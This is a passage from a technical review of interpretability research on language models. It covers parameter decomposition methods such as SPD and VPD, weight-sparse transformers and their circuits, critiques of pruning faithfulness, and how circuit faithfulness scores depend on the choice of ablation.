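- *Shrinkage.* On the pentagon network, the components pointed in the right directions but were about 11% too short, probably because the penalty on complexity worked against the other losses.

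*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of this method. In stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), each piece is rank-one and confined to a single matrix, so a piece of an MLP matrix in the 28-million-weight model would have only 3,840 numbers. SPD also introduced random masks, and it learned the causal importance of each piece, which made both k and the gradients unnecessary. On the pentagon network, the lengths of the pieces were now within 1% of the correct values.

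A harder test used the same network with an extra matrix in the middle that passes its input on unchanged. APD failed on this network. SPD could use up to 20 pieces per matrix, but it used only five for the first matrix, one per feature, and two for the extra matrix, the fewest that can add up to it.

The two methods also disagreed about the network with 100 functions. Both split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts. For the output matrix, APD found about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found 50 pieces that the network needs together on every input, so they are effectively one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's result came from a bad choice of k, but they also say they had been unsure what the correct answer was. Recovering the "ground truth" is therefore a less reliable test than it sounds, even in a network with one MLP layer.

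SPD had trouble with language models because random masks are too weak a test. With thousands of unneeded pieces, the errors from removing a random selection tend to cancel, so a decomposition can do well on average even though some combinations of removals ruin the output. Braun and colleagues trained a decomposition without adversarial masks, then searched for bad combinations and found some that made the predictions worse than random ones. Some pieces also had two unrelated functions, one when the input pointed along the read vector and the other when it pointed against it, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

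VPD, published in May 2026, added adversarial masks to deal with the first problem and the frequency loss to deal with the second. Because searching thoroughly for the worst masks at every training step would take too long, VPD keeps one set of masks from batch to batch and makes them slightly worse each time, with three steps of gradient ascent.

VPD also uses a much larger network to predict causal importance. SPD used a tiny network for each piece, and its only input was how strongly the model's input activated that piece. VPD uses a single eight-layer transformer that takes in the model's activations at every layer and every position, including later positions. Judging by its dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being studied. Researchers can check its predictions by ablation, so it isn't part of the explanation. But it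 predicts only which pieces matter on a given text, and researchers have to work out why separately.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They left the embedding and unembedding whole and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these were in use, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, 205 pieces, or 2.1% of those in use, have a causal importance above zero.

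To see how much of the model's ability these pieces capture, the researchers discarded the remainder Δ and measured the loss on new text with different masks. They also report *pretraining compute recovered*, which is the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss:

| Weights used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
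| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row mainly shows that the pieces add up to the original weights. The fourth row is the relevant one for a short explanation, because it keeps only the roughly 205 pieces that the method considers necessary. With those pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Random masks, which leave the other pieces at half strength on average, do noticeably better, so those other pieces evidently still contribute something.

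Braun and colleagues did not train directly on the measure in the fourth row, because a bad decomposition can also score well on it, as in the example with the diagonal piece. Training on it would have made that row look almost perfect. For comparison, they cite an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaces nearly all of the model it decomposes, but the percentages are hard to compare because the two models differ so much in size and training.

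The comparison with transcoders is more direct, since both methods were applied to the same model. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once with VPD pieces, per-layer transcoders or cross-layer transcoders. VPD raised the loss least, whether they matched the methods on active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or total parameters in the active units.

But VPD trains its pieces to reproduce the model's final output, which is close to what the test measures, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer did best on all of them. Its remaining advantage was that it did reasonably well on objectives it hadn't trained on, while the transcoders overfitted to their own.

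VPD's pieces are about as readable as transcoder features. The researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece or feature was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with pieces as with features from ordinary transcoders, if the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. It did better with pieces than with features from transcoders trained on the final output.

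VPD differs most clearly from transcoders in feature splitting. Braun and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. Each time, the model used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces (by a slightly different definition of use), and the accuracy and the number of active pieces hardly changed. Transcoders used almost all the features available, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000. So the number of pieces VPD finds seems to depend on the model rather than on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. The team found the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, although all of these were small.

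Splitting the weight matrices into pieces leaves the nonlinearity between them intact. In an MLP layer, pieces of the first matrix write to the 3,072 neurons, and pieces of the second matrix read from them after the nonlinearity. Many pieces share the same neurons, so the effect of one can depend on which others are active. Braun and colleagues trace how pieces influence each other in attribution graphs, for prompts such as "The princess lost her crown", but these graphs show only how strongly one piece influences another on a single text, not the function that connects them. Early measurements suggest that the interactions are simpler than they might have been.

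### Attention that several heads share

VPD can also split up attention layers without assuming that each head has its own function. A model stores the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one tall matrix. A piece of that matrix has a single read vector, but its write vector has a section for every head, so the piece can contribute to all the heads at once.

The attention score in head h then becomes a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

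score(i, j) = sum over pairs (c, k) of (V_c · x_i) × (U_c in head h · R U_k in head h) × (V_k · x_j)

The first factor measures how strongly the current position activates the query piece, and the last factor measures how strongly the earlier position activates the key piece. The middle factor comes from the weights alone. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, which is how this model encodes word order. The same pair of pieces can therefore raise the score of a nearby token and lower the score of a distant one.

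Braun and colleagues examined the second of the four layers, which has six heads. Only 15 pieces of its query matrix and 48 of its key matrix are in use. One head is a typical previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads also attend to it to some degree.

Two pieces produce the attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. Query piece 316 and key piece 329 have the largest weights in their matrices, and the model needs them on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their middle factor is large at short distances and small or negative at longer ones, in several heads at once. Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect on the average attention pattern. Subtracting this pair's contribution from the attention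 scores on particular texts also eliminated the attention to recent tokens.

Studying one head at a time would have revealed a strong previous-token head and a few weak ones, but not that they rely on the same pieces. The researchers report weak evidence that the heads carry different information when they attend to the same place. Their OV matrices read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as little as random ones would, or slightly less. Spreading attention to the previous token across several heads may therefore let the layer copy more information from that token than a single head could.

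The same query piece also contributes to a different behaviour. It combines with key piece 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words, to make heads attend to the most recent boundary in the text. Different heads do this over different distances. The model needs this key piece on only 16% of tokens. Information about the boundary's position should help the model close brackets or continue a list, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use it.

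A more selective example is query piece 308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active on most of these verbs but has no causal importance there. It becomes important mainly after words such as "it" and "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". This is because a query has no effect unless a key matches it, and the two key pieces that match this one respond to "it" and "there" respectively. The pairing with the "it" key is imprecise, so a verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

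These examples support the claim that attention behaviours can span heads, at least in this layer. Each VPD piece belongs to one matrix, and a separate clustering step is meant to join pieces that form a larger mechanism. That step groups pieces needed at the same token position, so it can't join a query piece and a key piece that act at different positions. The researchers found these pairs by looking at the weights and rarely used the clusters.

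### How hard should one try to break it?

The requirement that one can remove unneeded pieces in any combination is what distinguishes VPD from easier ways of getting a sparse description, and the published decomposition meets it only in part. Braun and colleagues tested it by searching for damaging masks for longer and longer. All the texts in a batch of 128 shared the same masks, and the search could never touch pieces that the method considered fully necessary:

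| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8. At 320 steps, the altered model does worse than this because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. At 20 steps, its text is still partly coherent.

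Braun and colleagues answer that we shouldn't demand complete robustness. Suppose a model has 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on the current input, and because of superposition each shifts the same number by 0.01, up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3, which the model can tolerate. If a search removes only the circuits pushing down, the rest shift it by about 5. This changes the output completely, although none of the circuits was doing anything useful. Under the strictest rule, all 1,000 would count as necessary, and the explanation would be no shorter than the model.

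They suggest instead that a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations someone would realistically want to make, such as removing the pieces for a certain topic, on the texts that person cares about. They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness that takes.

The argument shows that some failures are harmless, but not that these ones are. The researchers made all the texts in a batch share their masks so that the search couldn't exploit chance noise in a single text, and the output still collapsed. That suggests the decomposition has at least some systematic flaws. Braun and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible and list its absence as a limitation of their work. Until someone achieves that robustness, explanations of different texts aren't guaranteed to fit together.

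### Decomposing only what one needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and most questions concern only part of its behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) develops a version of parameter decomposition that finds only the parts involved in processing a chosen set of texts.

One can't simply run the ordinary method on those texts. Their activations cover only some of the directions that the model uses, and in all other directions the pieces would be arbitrary. Removing one could then have unpredictable effects on other texts. Targeted decomposition trains on two streams of text at once, the target texts and a sample of everything else, and lets the remainder Δ hold whatever the target texts don't need:

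- On target texts, an adversarial search can remove any part of Δ, so the pieces must reproduce the output without it.
- On other texts, Δ is always fully present, so the pieces don't have to explain them.
- The importance loss counts both streams, which discourages pieces that are also active on other texts without good reason.

Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the toy network's 100 functions. The method found exactly three pieces in the matrix leading into the neurons and took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

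They then returned to the four-layer language model and targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition used 77 pieces. As a check, they also decomposed the model for each line separately. Of the 77, 32 had a close match in both runs, 18 only in the numpy run and 19 only in the pandas run. The other eight had no close match in either, so the results were consistent, but not perfectly.

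The researchers also tried a broader target, CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 pieces, with about 90 active per token, and used roughly 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. The researchers then built a model from these pieces alone. Its divergence from the original model was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried, where it tended to repeat a single word, such as "the" in English.

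Some pieces were surprisingly specific. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces made the model worse at CSS and didn't change its performance on other languages. However, many of the 1,638 pieces also have uses outside CSS, so deleting them all would remove more than the model's knowledge of CSS.

The largest model in the study has 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embedding, about the size of GPT-2 small. For the same two lines of Python, targeted decomposition found 248 pieces. Deleting the pieces specific to one line erased the model's completion of that line, and the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. The pieces from an ordinary decomposition of the two lines also reproduced the completions, but removing them had large side effects.

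Vigouroux and Sharkey also rewired the model, much as Braun and colleagues had done with emoticons. They took two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the write vectors within each pair. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code, and its other predictions hardly changed. The swap is better evidence than a successful deletion, because the pieces are never trained to behave sensibly when rewired. They tried it only on these two pairs, so they didn't select the result from many attempts.

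Two memorised phrases are easy to edit, as Vigouroux and Sharkey point out, and knowledge about the world will probably be harder. Redundancy may also be a bigger problem than in a full decomposition. If the model has two ways to produce the same output, the pieces need to capture only one of them, and the other can end up in Δ.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which ties parameter decomposition to features in the activations, proposes a more systematic test of edits. The test uses a separately trained SAE to choose a feature, deletes the pieces with the strongest effect on that feature, and runs the model on a million tokens. The score is the change in the chosen feature divided by the change in all other features, and it is compared with the score from deleting random pieces.

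### Is a transformer sparse in this sense?

All these methods assume that a model uses only a small fraction of its mechanisms at a time. Braun and colleagues assume this because they think a network without distinct parts for different inputs couldn't be decomposed at all. They also note that one would first have to accept that such "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks. There are reasons to doubt that a transformer divides into such distinct parts.

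The count of 205 pieces per token depends on treating causal importance as yes-or-no. The researchers acknowledge that pieces affect the output by larger and smaller amounts, and that a longer list would be more accurate. The loss figures suggest that this extra accuracy matters. In terms of loss, keeping only the pieces the model supposedly needs undoes the last 88% of its training, which may have gone into many small contributions that no short list can include.

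Some of the most important pieces aren't sparse. The query and key pieces behind previous-token attention, for example, are active almost everywhere, and in the toy network with 100 functions, the whole output matrix behaved as a single unit. The method can represent such mechanisms, but it can't make them easier to understand by splitting them up.

Two runs of the method may not find the same pieces. According to Vigouroux and Sharkey, when researchers decomposed the four-layer model again from a different random start, the closest matches between pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their own targeted runs agreed much better, especially in the read vectors. Two runs can differ without either being wrong. If a model always needs two pieces together, as with an identity matrix, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane work equally well. Still, the low similarity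 means that one shouldn't treat each of the 10,000 pieces as a unique part of the model.

Larger models matter most, but the evidence about them is indirect because, as of July 2026, no one had fully decomposed a model larger than the four-layer one that Braun and colleagues studied. In inneratom-ai's neuron counts, larger models needed more neurons per token, though these were a smaller share of the total. If rank-one pieces follow the same pattern, a large model could be sparser than the four-layer one and still need thousands of pieces for every token.

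## Training models with few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of an ordinary model, where nearly every neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few of those dimensions, which should leave no interference weights.

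### Keeping most weights at zero

The models have almost the same architecture as GPT-2, and they learn from Python code that larger language models wrote. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Every weight still receives an update at the next step, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

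Most points in the network also keep only the largest quarter of their activations. The models have one dense part, a table that adds a score for each possible next token based on the current token alone. Storing these scores separately leaves the sparse weights free for other uses.

### Pruning to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one component of a head's query, key or value vector), or a residual channel (one dimension of the residual stream) at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight. For example, a neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another makes three nodes and two edges.

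The search learns a number τ for each node, which is the same for every prompt and every token position:

m = 1 if τ > 0, otherwise 0

activation used = m × actual activation + (1 − m) × average activation

pruning loss = task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

This is mean ablation, with the average taken over the whole training distribution. It is stricter than the version Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, which averaged only over sentences with the same template. It also finds nodes that activation patching would miss. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and each pair of contrasting prompts uses the same variable name. Patching between the two prompts would not change the nodes that copy the name, although the model needs them.

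A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's final logits, and they say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit decides how to end a Python string. After `print("Circuit sparsity`, the model should close with a double quote, and after the same text with a single opening quote, it should close with a single one. The names and numbers of the parts come from the circuit diagram that Gao and colleagues published:

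| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Residual channels 205 and 207 | At the opening quote, one registers single quotes and the other double quotes |
| Neurons 2790 and 863, in the first MLP layer | Combine these two channels and write to the next two |
| Residual channel 985 | Positive for either kind of quote |
| Residual channel 460 | Positive for a double quote, negative for a single one |
| Key channel 1 of head 82, in attention layer 10 | Reads channel 985, which marks the opening quote as the place to attend to |
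| Query channel 1 of the same head | Has a constant positive value at the last token |
| Value channel 0 of the same head | Reads channel 460 and carries the type of quote forward |
| Residual channel 83 | Receives the head's output at the last token and determines the closing quote |

The MLP layer computes two facts about the opening token, that it is a quote and which kind it is. The head uses the first fact to find the token and copies the second. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, counting a channel twice if one layer writes to it and another reads from it. Unlike an attribution graph, it shows why the head attends where it does.

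The head's query could have depended on the text, so the researchers tested whether this mattered by fixing the query at a constant value across all kinds of code. This raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. They also looked at channel 83 outside the task. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though they picked this example because it was so clean.

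The two neurons and the head's channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think one could have found the circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first. This is less likely for their other examples. A circuit that counts nested brackets has six channels with 283 edges, and its neighbouring components add another 1,217.

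The bracket circuit is nevertheless the better test of understanding, because it led to predictions about the full, unpruned model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign that the list is nested and needs two closing brackets. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give 0.025, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists. It should also treat a flat list as nested when an earlier code comment contains an unmatched bracket. Both predictions were correct. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

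### Size, capability and scale

Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same loss on general code. This ratio held whatever task loss the researchers aimed for. Removing a circuit from its model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Sparsity makes models less capable. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero shrank the circuits but made the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions, because the same number of connections can then be spread over more neurons and channels. Training for longer improved predictions but generally led to larger circuits.

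The models in this comparison had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues say that keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. In the post announcing the work, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says frontier models will probably never be trained directly with this method, and hopes instead for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3.

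Another approach is to make the activations very sparse and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active on any token. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons (median 12) gave the predicted token at least 95% of its original probability. However, each circuit explains only one prompt. Each neuron also still connects to all 256 residual channels, so a circuit of 12 neurons can involve thousands of weights, compared with nine weights in the string circuit.

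### Bridges to a dense model

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls interpretable pretraining, which requires training a new model, a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with *bridges*.

A bridge translates between the two models' residual streams, and there is one before every attention block and every MLP block. Its encoder converts dense activations into sparse-model activations, and its decoder converts them back. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training has three aims:

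- The encoder and decoder should predict each model's activations from the other's.
- If the dense model runs up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true if the sparse model runs first and the dense model takes over.

Ideally, any mixture of dense and sparse layers would work. There are too many mixtures to train on, so the researchers used only those that switch once between the two types.

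They tested the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quote and calculated how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

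These preliminary results, from two hand-picked channels, show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the answer, but ordinary steering vectors can do that too. The results don't show that the dense model computes the type of quote with the same few connections.

### Drori's replication

Pruning is a kind of training, because it searches through an enormous number of possible masks for one that gives the right answers. It might therefore find a circuit that can do the task but isn't the one the model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) cites earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

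Drori trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of indirect object identification. For choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models did better than the dense one, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. Four further tests suggest that they can still misdescribe the model:

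- *A nonsense task.* Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10, so the nonsense was harder, but not by much.
- *A missing attention pattern.* In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the remaining value channels are active almost only on names, so there is nothing else to copy.
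- *Changed roles.* One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another detected questions only after pruning.
- *Different behaviour on new inputs.* The prompts for pruning had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", always with names of opposite genders. A circuit could match the first name's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it wasn't using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits followed the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

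Layer normalisation may explain some of this. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, and the residual stream has a length of 10. After normalisation, the right answer has a strength of 5/10 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only one node but also shrinks the stream to a length of 1, the strength is still 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the other nine nodes look unnecessary. When Drori fixed the normalisation scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so fixing the factors isn't a complete solution.

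Drori presents these results as a criticism of the pruning method, not of weight-sparse training. The results may also overstate the problem in the original work, because Drori replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. A commenter under the post, apparently from the OpenAI team, praised the evidence that nodes change roles but was surprised by the zeros, since "our experiments" had generally given smaller circuits with averages.

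Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits are not fully faithful. A stricter test replaces the activation of a supposedly irrelevant node with its value on some other text instead of its average, and their early results suggested that this test is much harder to pass. The bracket circuit has better support than most because its predictions held in the unpruned model. The sixteenfold difference in size has no such support, because the pruning procedure that produced it rewards only small circuits and low task loss. Drori suggests choosing a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

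Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar problems in that work. With enough nodes to choose from, it is possible to get almost any result by removing a set whose effects cancel out. The commenter recommended letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, as VPD does with its masks.

### Describing one weight at a time

One can also study a sparse model without pruning it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from otherwise intact models to find the texts on which each weight matters. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: one of Gao's, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

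For each weight, they found the token positions where removing it changed the predictions most. A language model read the text around these positions and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what the positions have in common. One function, for example, is true when the current token is "import" or "from". To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the function is true:

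recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

The *inverse* is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

Suppose the original loss is 2.0000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.0010. Restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.0001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. Recovery and the inverse needn't add up to 1, because a change at one token can affect later ones. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that is true on more than half of all tokens fails automatically, since it would recover most of the effect even though it is uninformative.

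The table shows the share of weights that passed on the text used to write the functions, on one sample of new text, and reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

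The models ranked in the same order across different thresholds and language models, although the choice of language model could change the rates by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from the measurement, because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, and removing one often has an effect too small to describe reliably. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strictest test.

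Single weights can have more specific roles than the neurons they feed. One neuron in Gao's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The functions can refer only to nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that matters inside an unfinished string or when a sentence is about a person. They describe when a weight matters but not what it does. All the new text came from the same distribution as the old, so the results don't show whether the descriptions would hold on unfamiliar inputs.

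### Factorising an existing model

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a way to get sparse connections without training a sparse model. Their method, SWD, approximates a weight matrix W as a product of two matrices A and B that consist largely of zeros. If h is an input to the matrix, SWD looks for the A and B that

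minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

A row of new units lies between A and B. Each unit reads from the inputs where its column of A is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row of B is nonzero. One such unit can replace many direct connections.

Each unit is a rank-one piece of the matrix, as in parameter decomposition, but SWD limits how many connections the units have, whereas VPD limits how many units the model needs on each input. SWD also needs little data. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, it reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a modified version of VPD needed about a million. It can also work from the weights alone, by minimising the difference between W and AB. That version stays closer to the original weights but predicts text less well when A and B are very sparse.

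Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits on four tasks, including indirect object identification. When the replacements predicted text equally well, SWD circuits needed far fewer edges than the others to preserve the behaviour, and removing far fewer edges was enough to destroy it. The result was similar for single matrices in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Counting edges gives SWD a large advantage, though, because a transcoder feature for that GPT-2 matrix can have 3,072 input connections and 768 output connections. SWD's units aren't very sparse either. The factors in the main comparison have about 1.2 million nonzero entries, half as many as the original matrix. If they form about 770 units, as they do for each such matrix in another of the paper's experiments, each unit has around 1,500 connections on average, compared with a few dozen for a neuron in one of Gao's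 models.

The researchers also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small together. The combined errors gave a loss of 3.90, and fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights had a loss of 3.45 but used about 140 times as much text. SWD's circuits were comparable to the sparse-trained model's on two tasks and better on the other two, where removing the sparse-trained model's circuits had almost no effect or improved performance. But both models had about a third as many nonzero weights as the dense one, whereas Gao's sparsest model had a thousandth, so the comparison did not test weight-sparse training at its best.

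Fine-tuning also weakens the main advantage of starting from an existing model, because it trains the factors to predict text rather than to match GPT-2's weights or activations. The result may therefore compute some things differently from the original. A unit with few connections also may not have a clear meaning. Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit for comparing years and judged four to be related to numbers or quantities, one to syntax and one to names. They also found that units feeding into a nonlinearity often affect one another, and caution against treating each as independent or as having a single meaning.

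## Does a circuit describe what the model really does?

A small circuit can give the right answer while leaving out most of what the model uses to reach it. Braun and colleagues show this with the prompt "The princess lost her crown" in the four-layer language model that they had split into about 10,000 rank-one pieces. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched in two ways for the shortest list of pieces that kept "her" likely. In one search, they switched off every piece that wasn't on the list, and six pieces were enough. In the other, an adversary could also switch unlisted pieces back on, fully or partly, in whatever combination did the most damage, and the resulting list had 150 pieces.

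The table shows the probability of "her" with each circuit:

| Setting of the unlisted pieces | Six pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Chosen by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. This circuit does better than the full model, but the last row of the table shows that the rest of the model does not only interfere.

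A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the six pieces put "her" 3 ahead of "his" in the logits. Elsewhere in the model, one piece adds 5 to "his" and another subtracts 5 from it. "Her" leads by 3 if both of these pieces are on or both are off, but "his" leads by 2 if only the first is on. The piece that subtracts from "his" is therefore part of why the model outputs "her", but a test that switches off both pieces can't detect this. Braun and colleagues give the same explanation for the real circuit, which raises "her" but doesn't suppress the routes to other words.

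A similar problem appears with the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close the bracket. Removing the relevant attention outputs of the second layer from the full model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from a circuit of 158 pieces, with the rest of the model turned off, left the probability at almost 1, so someone who studied only the circuit would think this attention layer was irrelevant.

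The 150-piece circuit isn't a perfect account either. Some of its pieces may be there only because the adversary exploited harmless interference. It also scores 0.443 after a brief search, below the model's own 0.586, so something is still missing. Braun and colleagues believe the weaker test gives misleading results in much of the literature on circuits, though they demonstrated the problem only in their own model.

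### The score depends on the ablation

Most published circuits have faced only the weaker kind of test, in which researchers remove everything outside the circuit at once. Even then, they have to decide what to put in its place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then tested the indirect-object circuit again. Wang and colleagues had reported that it preserves 87% of the model's logit difference, using mean ablation of heads at particular token positions. Each of these changes moves the score:

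| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, at least when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the average activation from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
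| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change, to the order of averaging, can alter the score substantially. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives a score of 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

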